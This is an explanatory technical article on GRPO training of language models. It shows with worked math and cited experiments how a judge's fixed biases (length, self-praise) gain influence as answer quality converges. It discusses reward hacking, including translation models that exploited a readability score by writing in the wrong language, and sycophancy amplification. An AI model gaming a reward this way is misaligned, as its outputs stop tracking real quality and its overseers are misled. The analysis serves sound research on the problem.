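# Shrinking output diversity in reinforcement learning and the growing weight of judge bias

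## How a judge's scores train a language model

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but usually can't check an essay or a travel plan, so a second model, called the judge, scores those.

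Reinforcement learning of this kind tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Judges also have stable biases that have little to do with an answer's merit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists higher scores for longer answers among the most prominent. If the model's answers also become more similar in quality, the judge has fewer real differences to score, and its biases determine more of the ranking. Training would then increasingly teach the model to produce whatever the judge overrates.

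### One training step

Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy produces eight answers by random sampling, and these eight form a *group*. The judge scores each one out of ten: 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 9 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is 2. Each answer then receives an *advantage*:

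$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$. The formula gives +1.5 for each of the two 9s, 0 for each of the three 6s and −1.5 for the 3. The update adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two best answers more probable and those in the below-average answers less probable.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer that the judge scored 9 contains a good explanation followed by a paragraph praising that explanation, the update reinforces the praise too.

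Subtracting the mean removes the absolute level of the scores, so a judge that gave every answer two extra points would leave all eight advantages unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so small score gaps in one group, including gaps that come from a bias, count as much as large gaps in another.

This procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a modification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict an answer's score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares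 with the others in its group. The DeepSeekMath runs drew 64 answers per question. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers for each of 32 prompts, or 256 per step.

Some details of the formula vary between implementations. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage depends on the convention for computing the standard deviation. In the example above, dividing the summed squares by seven instead of eight gives a standard deviation of 2.14 instead of 2 and cuts the top advantage from 1.5 to 1.4. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are equal. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so its scores don't change the policy.

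GRPO limits how far the policy can move. It clips each update, so that a token gains nothing further once its probability has shifted by more than a set fraction (20% is a common choice) since sampling. It also usually includes a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training objective loses a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is normally the policy's own starting point. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

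$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give to that token. The expression is zero where the two agree. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.5 and the expression comes to about 0.19. The coefficient in the DeepSeekMath runs was 0.04, which brings the penalty for that token below 0.01. Next to an advantage of 1.5 this is a light restraint.

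Some teams omit the KL penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). When the penalty is used, it grows with the policy's distance from the reference model, whether the policy has moved toward better answers or only toward higher-scoring ones. Pan and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that a KL penalty alone does not prevent *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

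### Checkers and judges

GRPO can use numerical rewards from any source. A *verifiable reward* comes from a rule that gives an answer a fixed amount if a checker finds it correct and zero otherwise. Much of the research on GRPO uses such rewards, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A *judged reward* comes from a model, which may be a reward model or an ordinary language model instructed to grade. A reward model is typically a network trained on pairs of answers to output a higher number for the one people preferred.

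GRPO eliminates the network that PPO uses to predict expected scores, but the original DeepSeekMath runs still scored answers with a trained reward model. Pan and colleagues describe GRPO as having replaced the reward model with a rule, which fits many later runs but not the original ones. Reinforcement learning increasingly delegates the reward to language-model judges, according to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which tests how well judges determine whether cited sources support the claims in research reports.

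When eight solutions are correct and equally good, a checker gives them all the same score, so the group drops out of training. A judge often gives the same eight slightly different scores, and the update treats the differences as meaningful. Judges also produce ties, especially on coarse scales. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures ties by the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical scores and by the share of groups in which every score is the same. In the sky example, 4 of the 28 pairs (14%) tie.

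### Entropy, diversity and spread

*Policy entropy* measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. At one position in an answer, with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the possible tokens, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

If a vocabulary has four tokens, each with probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one token has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94. If one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it falls to 0.17, and the model will nearly always write the same token. Policy entropy is this entropy averaged over the tokens of an answer, and then over answers and prompts.

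The update can lower entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which training reinforces winning answers, the distribution concentrates on them, and the policy then explores fewer alternatives. Xu and colleagues give a more exact condition for a simplified policy in which each token's probability can be adjusted separately. Reinforcing a token lowers entropy if the token was already probable (specifically, if $\log p$ exceeds $-H$) and raises it if the token was rare. In the middle distribution above, reinforcing the 0.7 token sharpens the distribution, while reinforcing one of the 0.1 tokens flattens it. Penalties do the opposite. The net effect therefore depends on whether the high advantages fall mainly on tokens that were already probable. In Xu and colleagues' GRPO runs on mathematics problems, the entropy-lowering changes outweighed the others, and entropy fell.

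*Response diversity* is how much whole answers to the same prompt differ. One common measure, used in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), represents each answer's meaning as a vector and averages the distance between all pairs in the group. Another, semantic entropy, counts paraphrases as one answer, as *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains.

Entropy is an easily computed but imperfect proxy for diversity. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that next-token entropy captures local uncertainty, whereas diversity is a property of the whole sequence, whose exact entropy is infeasible to compute. A model can be uncertain about every adjective and still give the same advice each time. The two do seem to move together in GRPO training, where Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a strong positive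 correlation. But Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, cites an analysis in which training with verifiable rewards raised token entropy while the final answers became less varied. Liu's own measurements are of direct preference optimization, a different method that trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Token entropy there ended at 66% of the base model's level, while the share of questions on which ten samples all fell into one cluster rose from 0% to 4%. That rise is small for what Liu calls a collapse, but the gap between the two measures is still worth noting.

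Diversity is in turn different from *quality spread*, the standard deviation of true quality among the answers in a group. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the policy returns these three answers:

- "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap."
- "Wait until the pot is bubbling, lower the egg in gently, give it ten minutes and finish with an ice bath."
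- "Two minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap."

The ten-minute answers share little wording and are about equally good. The two short answers differ by one word, but one of them is wrong. How much the answers in a group vary in wording therefore doesn't determine how much they vary in quality.

*Reward spread* is the standard deviation of the scores, which is 2 in the sky example. Anyone running the training can read it from the logs, but measuring quality spread requires an outside reference, such as careful human grading. Reward spread mixes real differences in quality with whatever else moves the judge's scores, so a narrowing reward spread alone doesn't show which part has shrunk.

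### Bias and noise

The score of an answer can be split into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{bonus for an irrelevant feature} + \text{random error}.$$

Suppose a judge scores two answers of equal quality, one long and one short. It adds half a point for length, which is its *fixed judge bias*, and its scores have random error with a standard deviation of half a point, which is *judge noise*. If the judge scores each answer once, the short answer may well win. If it scores each answer 25 times, the error in the average shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the long answer keeps its extra half point. Something similar happens over a training run. Noise raises the scores of different answers at different times, so its effects largely cancel over many updates, while the bias pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

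Published measurements suggest that the stable part of a judge's error is larger than the random part. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, had a judge score the same answers ten times. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three judges scoring the same answers, it was 0.100 to 0.221. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* treats disagreement between judges as reward noise. But in a run that uses one judge throughout, the *MÖVE* figures suggest that much of this disagreement would recur every time the judge scored the same answer, which is more troublesome than noise.

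Part of a judge's bias is harmless in GRPO. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models each judge as having a constant offset, lenient or strict, and shows that balancing several judges reduces it, whereas collecting more answers or more questions does not. GRPO removes a constant offset when it subtracts the group's mean score. A bias that raises some answers' scores relative to others in the group remains. Balancing judges offers less protection against this kind of bias, because a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers, stays in the average.

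Noise can also do damage before it averages out. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that GRPO suffers when scores for the same answer vary widely relative to the true differences between answers in the group. Bias likewise does damage when the spread of the bonus is large relative to those differences.

### The claim as a chain

The concern about shrinking diversity and judge bias rests on four links:

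1. Policy entropy falls during reinforcement learning.
2. Whole answers to the same prompt become more alike.
3. Quality spread narrows faster than the spread of the feature that the judge overrates.
4. The fixed bias then decides more of the ranking within each group, and so more of what the policy learns.

The argument depends mostly on the third link. If answers become alike in every respect, including length, they all receive the same length bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bias gains influence only if the answers become similar in quality but still differ in length, for example if all eight are correct but range from 150 to 400 words. That is plausible for easy prompts. On hard prompts, where some attempts succeed and others fail, quality may still vary widely however similar the wording becomes.

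Zhu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the spread in quality among a model's answers can become very small. They had five models answer each of 80 questions ten times, and the same five models scored the answers on a ten-point scale. The estimated variance in quality between one model's answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two weakest models by the panel's scores. It was 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The residual, which combines random error with individual judges' reactions to particular answers, was still 0.66 for Gemini and 0.83 for Claude. However, the study compares finished models, so it doesn't show how the spread changes during training. Gemini and Claude also averaged close to 9 out of 10, and scores that near the top of the scale may hide differences in quality that harder questions would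 reveal.

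## Why a fixed bias counts for more among answers of similar quality

In symbols, the split of a judge's score into quality, bonus and random error is

$$s_i = q_i + b f_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $q_i$ its true quality, $f_i$ the amount of the irrelevant feature it contains, $b$ the bonus per unit of that feature, and $\varepsilon_i$ the random error. For a yes-or-no feature, such as a closing sentence in which the answer praises itself, $f_i$ is 1 or 0. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same additive form before planting a bonus in a judge and training on its scores.

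Assume for now that the three parts are unrelated, so that self-praising answers are on average neither better nor worse than the rest. Their variances then add up:

$$\sigma_s^2 = \sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the quality spread and $b\sigma_f$ is the spread in scores that the bias causes. Bias leverage is the ratio of the two:

$$L = \frac{b\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_q}.$$

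Without noise, the bias accounts for $L^2/(1+L^2)$ of the score variance. When the leverage $L$ is small, this share grows roughly as $L^2$, so doubling $L$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share from about 1% to almost 4%.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for training on the sum of several rewards. In a very large group, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Squaring this correlation gives the reward's share of the total variance. The paper considers rewards that developers combine on purpose, such as accuracy and readability, but the algebra is the same when the second reward is an unintended bias in the judge.

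A third quantity is the chance that an answer with the feature outscores an answer without it. If quality and noise are normally distributed, this is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

### One bonus at three quality spreads

Suppose the judge adds 0.2 points for self-praise, half the answers contain it, and for now the scores have no noise. A yes-or-no feature present in a fraction $p$ of answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, here 0.5, so the bias spreads the scores by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ points. The quality spread starts at 1.0 and narrows to 0.2 and then 0.1.

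| Quality spread | Bias leverage | Bias's share of score variance | Chance that self-praise wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 50% | 92% |

All three rows use the same judge. At a quality spread of 1.0, an answer with self-praise beats one without it only slightly more than half the time. At a spread of 0.1, it wins about twelve comparisons in thirteen.

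Half the group has the self-praise bonus, which raises the group's average score by 0.1. An answer without self-praise therefore loses an extra 0.1 when the group mean is subtracted. If its quality is one standard deviation above the group's average, its centred score is 0.9 in the first row, 0.1 in the second and zero in the third. So at a quality spread of 0.1, the update does not reinforce an answer that is better than roughly five in six of its competitors. If the answer were only half a standard deviation better than average at that spread, the update would make it less likely.

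Adding judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the bias's share of the variance to 1%, 17% and 33%, and the chance that self-praise wins to 56%, 74% and 84%. Noise also limits the bias's share of the variance. If the quality spread shrank to zero, that share would be half, or a fifth if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2.

This dilution helps little, because noise also reduces the influence of quality and so leaves leverage unchanged. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* considers how often the advantage has the right sign for an answer one standard deviation from the group mean, assuming normally distributed errors. For a group of eight and noise of 0.1, the model above gives practically 100%, 98% and 86% if the judge has no bias. For a better-than-average answer that lacks the self-praise, the bias lowers these to practically 100%, 86% and 50%. Averaging repeated scores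 would raise the unbiased 86% close to 100% but leave the 50% unchanged.

### What the update does with the bonus

The ranking matters because of what the policy learns from it. Suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta s}$, with $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For any property $g$ of an answer, the average changes by approximately

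$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(g, s).$$

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for training with a KL penalty, where the property is agreement with a user's false belief. For a yes-or-no property, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score between answers that have it and answers that don't. In the worked example, the push on self-praise is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$.

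Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive the same expression from GRPO in *Honesty Is a Race*. They study models that choose between two verdicts. The expected push toward one verdict, summed over a group of $n$ answers, is $(n-1)\,h(1-h)$ times the gap in expected reward, where $h$ is the current probability of that verdict. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

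The push on quality is $\text{Cov}(q,s) = \sigma_q^2$, which falls from 1.0 to 0.04 to 0.01 over the three cases, while the push on self-praise stays at 0.05. Narrowing therefore strengthens the bias here only relative to the push on quality, not in absolute terms.

These two pushes have different units, but we can compare them by converting both to score points. The expected rise in score from a small step is proportional to $\sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_f^2$, where the first term comes from better answers and the second from more self-praise. The bias therefore accounts for 1%, 20% or 50% of the immediate rise in training reward. Noise increases the variance of the scores but doesn't change their expected rise, so these percentages also hold for a noisy judge.

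The bias also has a more consistent effect across groups as the quality spread shrinks. In a group of eight with four self-praising answers, the update discourages self-praise if those four happen to be worse than the others by more than 0.2 points on average. This is common at a quality spread of 1.0, where the self-praising answers have the higher average score in only 61% of such groups. That share rises to 92% at a spread of 0.2 and 99.8% at 0.1. A weak bias that emerges only over thousands of contradictory updates at the start of a run can therefore later push the update toward self-praise in nearly every mixed group.

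Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and both pushes change:

| Quality spread | Push on self-praise, undivided | Push on quality, undivided | Push on self-praise, divided | Push on quality, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The division multiplies both pushes by the same number, so within a row it doesn't favour the bias over quality. But it keeps the update at full strength when much of the remaining difference between scores is bias. Without the division, the total update would shrink as the answers became similar, while the push on self-praise stayed the same. The division makes the push on self-praise grow sevenfold instead. If the quality spread went to zero, that push would approach 0.5, the standard deviation of the feature itself.

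The same effect is simplest in groups of two, where the division keeps only the sign of the score difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The winner gets a fixed positive advantage and the loser gets its negative, whether the margin was two points or a hundredth of a point. If one of the two answers praises itself, its average advantage therefore depends only on how often it wins. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, that average is 0.11, 0.52 and 0.84 in the three cases. Without the division, it is half the bonus, or 0.1, in all three.

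### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

The best-known proposal to drop the division arose from mathematics training and had nothing to do with judges. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, observed that questions on which almost all answers are right, or almost all wrong, have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives them extra weight. They called this a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses

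$$A_i = s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

and also removes a separate division by the length of each answer. According to the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this advantage equals that of an older method, which compares each answer with the average of the others, up to a constant factor of $n/(n-1)$.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a verifiable reward. Dr. GRPO kept the reasoning performance of GRPO and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. But they removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation at the same time, and removing the length division is an obvious explanation for the shorter answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

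For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation has a modest effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in groups of eight, once the all-right and all-wrong groups have dropped out, the division can favour one group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the factor in training and found it about 17% larger for hard prompts than for easy ones. The prompts differed more in how often they produced any update, with hard prompts doing so on an average of 2.14 steps per run and easy ones on 5.26.

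The extra weight also has some justification. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$, whereas GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Statisticians have long used the arcsine transform to keep the variance of a proportion roughly constant across its range. The paper therefore concludes that the difficulty bias is not an accidental side effect. Under GRPO's objective, improving a success rate from 98% to 99% is worth more than improving it from 50% to 51%. That preference is defensible if the checker judges answers correctly.

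None of this applies to a judge that gives fractional scores, because the standard deviation of those scores can be arbitrarily small. In the worked example, the scaling factor differs by a factor of seven between the widest and narrowest cases. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives a more extreme case, in which seven answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others each get −0.35, the same values as if one answer had been right and seven wrong. If the eighth answer won by a tenth of a point because it praised itself, GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as the only correct solution to a mathematics problem.

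Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about noise in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They model the reward as true usefulness plus random error and conclude that the division helps when scores are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a corresponding lower bound on the gradient's random error, and this bound rises as the reward variance falls. The same reasoning applies to a fixed bias, which, unlike noise, doesn't average out.

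Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 real user prompts with a reward model as the judge. Dropping the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges just overlap. The number of distinct answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28. On mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o judged the answers for both win rates, so any bias it shares with the reward model could have affected the results in either direction.

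Other comparisons also mostly favour dropping the division. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it generally worsened final performance on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it improved scores for how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty by an average of 0.06. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, the division made almost no difference on a survey-opinion task with two answers per group, and results were slightly worse with it when there were four.

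Algebraically, dropping the division by the standard deviation would not stop a judge's bias from taking over, because quality and bias keep the same proportions within each group. The closest test is a set of experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, who trained small models to translate English using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. It is the closest because one of the two rewards had a larger spread than the other and was easy to exploit. Their version of Dr. GRPO removed only the standard deviation, which makes the comparison cleaner than it would be with the original Dr. GRPO.

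In translation into Japanese, GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the model's outputs were in simple English, which scored very well on a readability formula meant for Japanese. Dr. GRPO had the same problem to a lesser degree, with readability at 0.77 and accuracy at 0.63. In translation into Chinese, Dr. GRPO didn't help. The share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO and 70.7% after Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's milder result in Japanese may come from the KL penalty, which restrains the policy more when the advantages are smaller.

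Ichihara and colleagues' solution is to standardize each reward separately before adding them, which cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. A developer can do this only when the rewards are separate numbers, but a judge's length bonus is already mixed into its score. Penalizing non-Chinese text directly cut the share further, to 1.2% or less for every method, but that required knowing the exploit.

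Equalizing the spreads may not be enough even for rewards that do arrive separately. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that can pursue an easy reward, which it always gets, or a harder and more important one, which it gets most of the time. Few answers earn both. The policy starts out choosing the harder reward 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time. Under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the separately standardized version, it chooses the harder reward more often at first but ends up with the easy one, because the easy one has the higher average payoff. Rescaling the advantages doesn't change that. A stylistic bonus is similarly dependable, since the policy collects it whenever it includes the feature, although the same answer can contain self-praise and be of high quality.

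Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies whatever separates the answers in a low-spread group, so it can also favour the better behaviour when the difference is one of real merit. Bottman and Oblomkov train models with a fixed reward for a verdict that no checker can confirm and a different reward for an honest verdict with a proof that a checker accepts. On one of their models, 77% of the attempted proofs are valid before training, so a simple comparison of averages implies that honesty survives if the reward for a valid proof is at least 1.3 times the reward for the uncheckable verdict. They calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would lower that requirement to 1.0.

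Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of scores in a group, its gradients shrink when scores become similar. If that happens on all prompts together, Adam largely scales the updates back up. Dr. GRPO still reduces the influence of groups with a small spread relative to groups with a large one in the same stretch of training, but it offers much less protection against a narrowing that affects every prompt.

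### When similar quality does not help the bias

All the calculations so far held the feature's spread constant while quality narrowed. If both spreads shrink by the same factor, leverage doesn't change. Suppose the quality spread falls from 1.0 to 0.2 while the share of self-praising answers rises from 50% to 99%. The feature's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so leverage is 0.1 before and after. A self-praising answer would still beat one without self-praise 76% of the time, but only 8% of groups of eight would contain both kinds.

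The factor $p(1-p)$ makes a yes-or-no bias self-limiting. The push is strongest when half the answers have the feature and almost zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Shapira and colleagues note the same for sycophancy, where training has little to amplify if a model is confident regardless of the user's opinion. When every answer has the feature, leverage is zero and the bias no longer affects the ranking, but only because the policy has fully adopted what the judge overrates. At the other end, a feature that appears in 1% of answers gets a push of 0.002, compared with 0.05 at 50%, and one that never appears gets none. This strongly affects whether training finds a planted bonus at all.

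Length has no such natural stopping point. If the judge adds 0.001 points per word and answers in a typical group differ by 100 words, the bias spreads the scores by 0.1, as self-praise did. After the average has risen from 200 words to 400, the answers may still differ by 100 words, and the pressure toward longer answers is then just as strong. That pressure ends only if the lengths converge, the judge stops favoring longer answers, or something else, such as a token limit, intervenes.

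If quality and the feature are unrelated, as assumed so far, the push on quality is $\sigma_q^2$, which is never negative. The bias can then add self-praise and, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, slow the improvement in quality, but it can't make the answers worse. It can do that only if answers with the feature tend to be lower in quality. Suppose self-praising answers are worse on average by 0.3 times the quality spread. At a spread of 1.0, they lose 0.3 points in quality and gain 0.2 from the bonus, so training discourages self-praise. At a spread of 0.2, they lose only 0.06 and still gain 0.2, so training encourages it. This reversal happens with or without the division. A judge's bias can therefore go unnoticed early in a run, when quality differences outweigh it, and start to influence the policy later even though the judge hasn't changed. Quality would begin to fall only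 at a very small spread, about 0.015 with these numbers.

If training with a KL penalty runs long enough, the effect of a fixed bias on the odds between two answers doesn't depend on the quality spread. Training ends up at the ideal policy for a penalty of strength $\beta$, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces how a shift in human raters' preferences passes into a trained model, notes that a fixed shift in reward then changes the odds between two answers by a fixed factor. For a bonus $b$, this factor is $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, self-praise goes from 50% of answers to 73%, however similar the answers are in quality.

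Dividing by the standard deviation makes the spread matter again, because the policy then effectively receives a bonus of $b/\sigma_s$. With $\beta = 1$ and the score spread held at its initial value, self-praise would reach 55%, 71% and 80% of answers in the three cases of the worked example. This calculation is rough, because in a real run the spread changes as the policy does, but it is a better argument for dropping the division than the original one about difficulty, at least when a judge supplies the reward and a KL penalty applies.

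Reinforcing good answers doesn't necessarily make a policy's answers more similar in quality. If quality $q$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{q/\beta}$, quality remains normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but its mean rises by $\sigma_q^2/\beta$. With $\sigma_q = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the average answer improves by two points and the answers differ as much as before. The spread stays the same because a normal distribution always has some better answers in its upper tail, whereas a real policy eventually runs out of them.

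When quality has a maximum, its spread shrinks as the average approaches that maximum. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and training multiplies probabilities by $e^{q}$, the average rises from 5 to about 9 and the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 1.0. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.1 at 99%. Narrowing is thus most likely on prompts that the policy has nearly mastered. On those prompts, a judge's scale may also have no room left for a bonus. If the maximum score is 10, an answer that deserves 9.9 can gain at most 0.1 points from self-praise, and one that deserves 10 can gain nothing. The additive model therefore overstates the bias among answers close to the top score, unless the judge reserves its highest scores for answers with the features it overrates.

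## Reasoning-model training runs: falling entropy and shrinking reward spread

Falling policy entropy is the first link of the chain and the one researchers have measured most often. Most of the measurements come from models trained on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks each answer. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest set in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven base models (models fresh from pre-training) from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each round drew eight answers to each of 512 prompts, and the runs had no KL penalty. They chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking.

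Every run lasted 2,400 gradient steps, and in each one entropy fell steeply at first and then drifted toward zero. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 both figures had passed 90%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two thirds of training.

Accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b .$$

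Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. $e^H$ is the effective number of equally likely next tokens. It is 4 when four tokens have equal probability and about 1.2 when one of the four has a probability of 97%. Under the formula, accuracy rises linearly as $e^H$ falls toward 1, where accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. With the invented values $a = 40$ and $b = 90$, accuracy would be 24% at an entropy of 0.5, 46% at 0.1 and 50% at 0.

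Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as showing that the policy gives up entropy to gain accuracy. The fit alone can't establish this, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and level off at the same time will lie close to a smooth curve, whether or not one change causes the other. Cui and colleagues also limit the law to runs with no measures to keep entropy from falling, and they note that other teams saw different patterns with other starting models or with training data the policy didn't generate.

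### Why reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy

A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. For a simplified policy in which training can adjust each logit separately, Cui and colleagues give the change in entropy after a small step of size $\eta$ as approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big),$$

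where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $A(a)$ its advantage. If likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This is the same balance between likely and rare tokens that Xu and colleagues describe, expressed as a single number.

The distribution from the first section has one token with probability 0.7, three with probability 0.1 each, and an entropy of 0.94. In this example, the right token gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the 0.7 token is right, its advantage is 0.3 and that of each other token is −0.7. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.41, and a step of 0.1 lowers entropy to 0.90. If one of the 0.1 tokens is right instead, its advantage is 0.9 and that of each other token is −0.1. The covariance is then −0.14, and the same step raises entropy to 0.95.

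The formula above applies to natural policy gradient. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the logit changes in proportion to $\pi(a)A(a)$ instead of $A(a)$, so the logits of likely tokens move even more relative to those of unlikely tokens.

Entropy therefore falls when the policy's first choice is usually right. Cui and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive afterwards. It was also larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. This matters for the third link of the chain because the push toward lower entropy is strongest on prompts the policy has nearly mastered, where its answers are also most likely to become similar in quality.

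A few tokens contribute most of the effect. At the first training step, covariance averaged 5.65 for the 0.02% of tokens where it was highest, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

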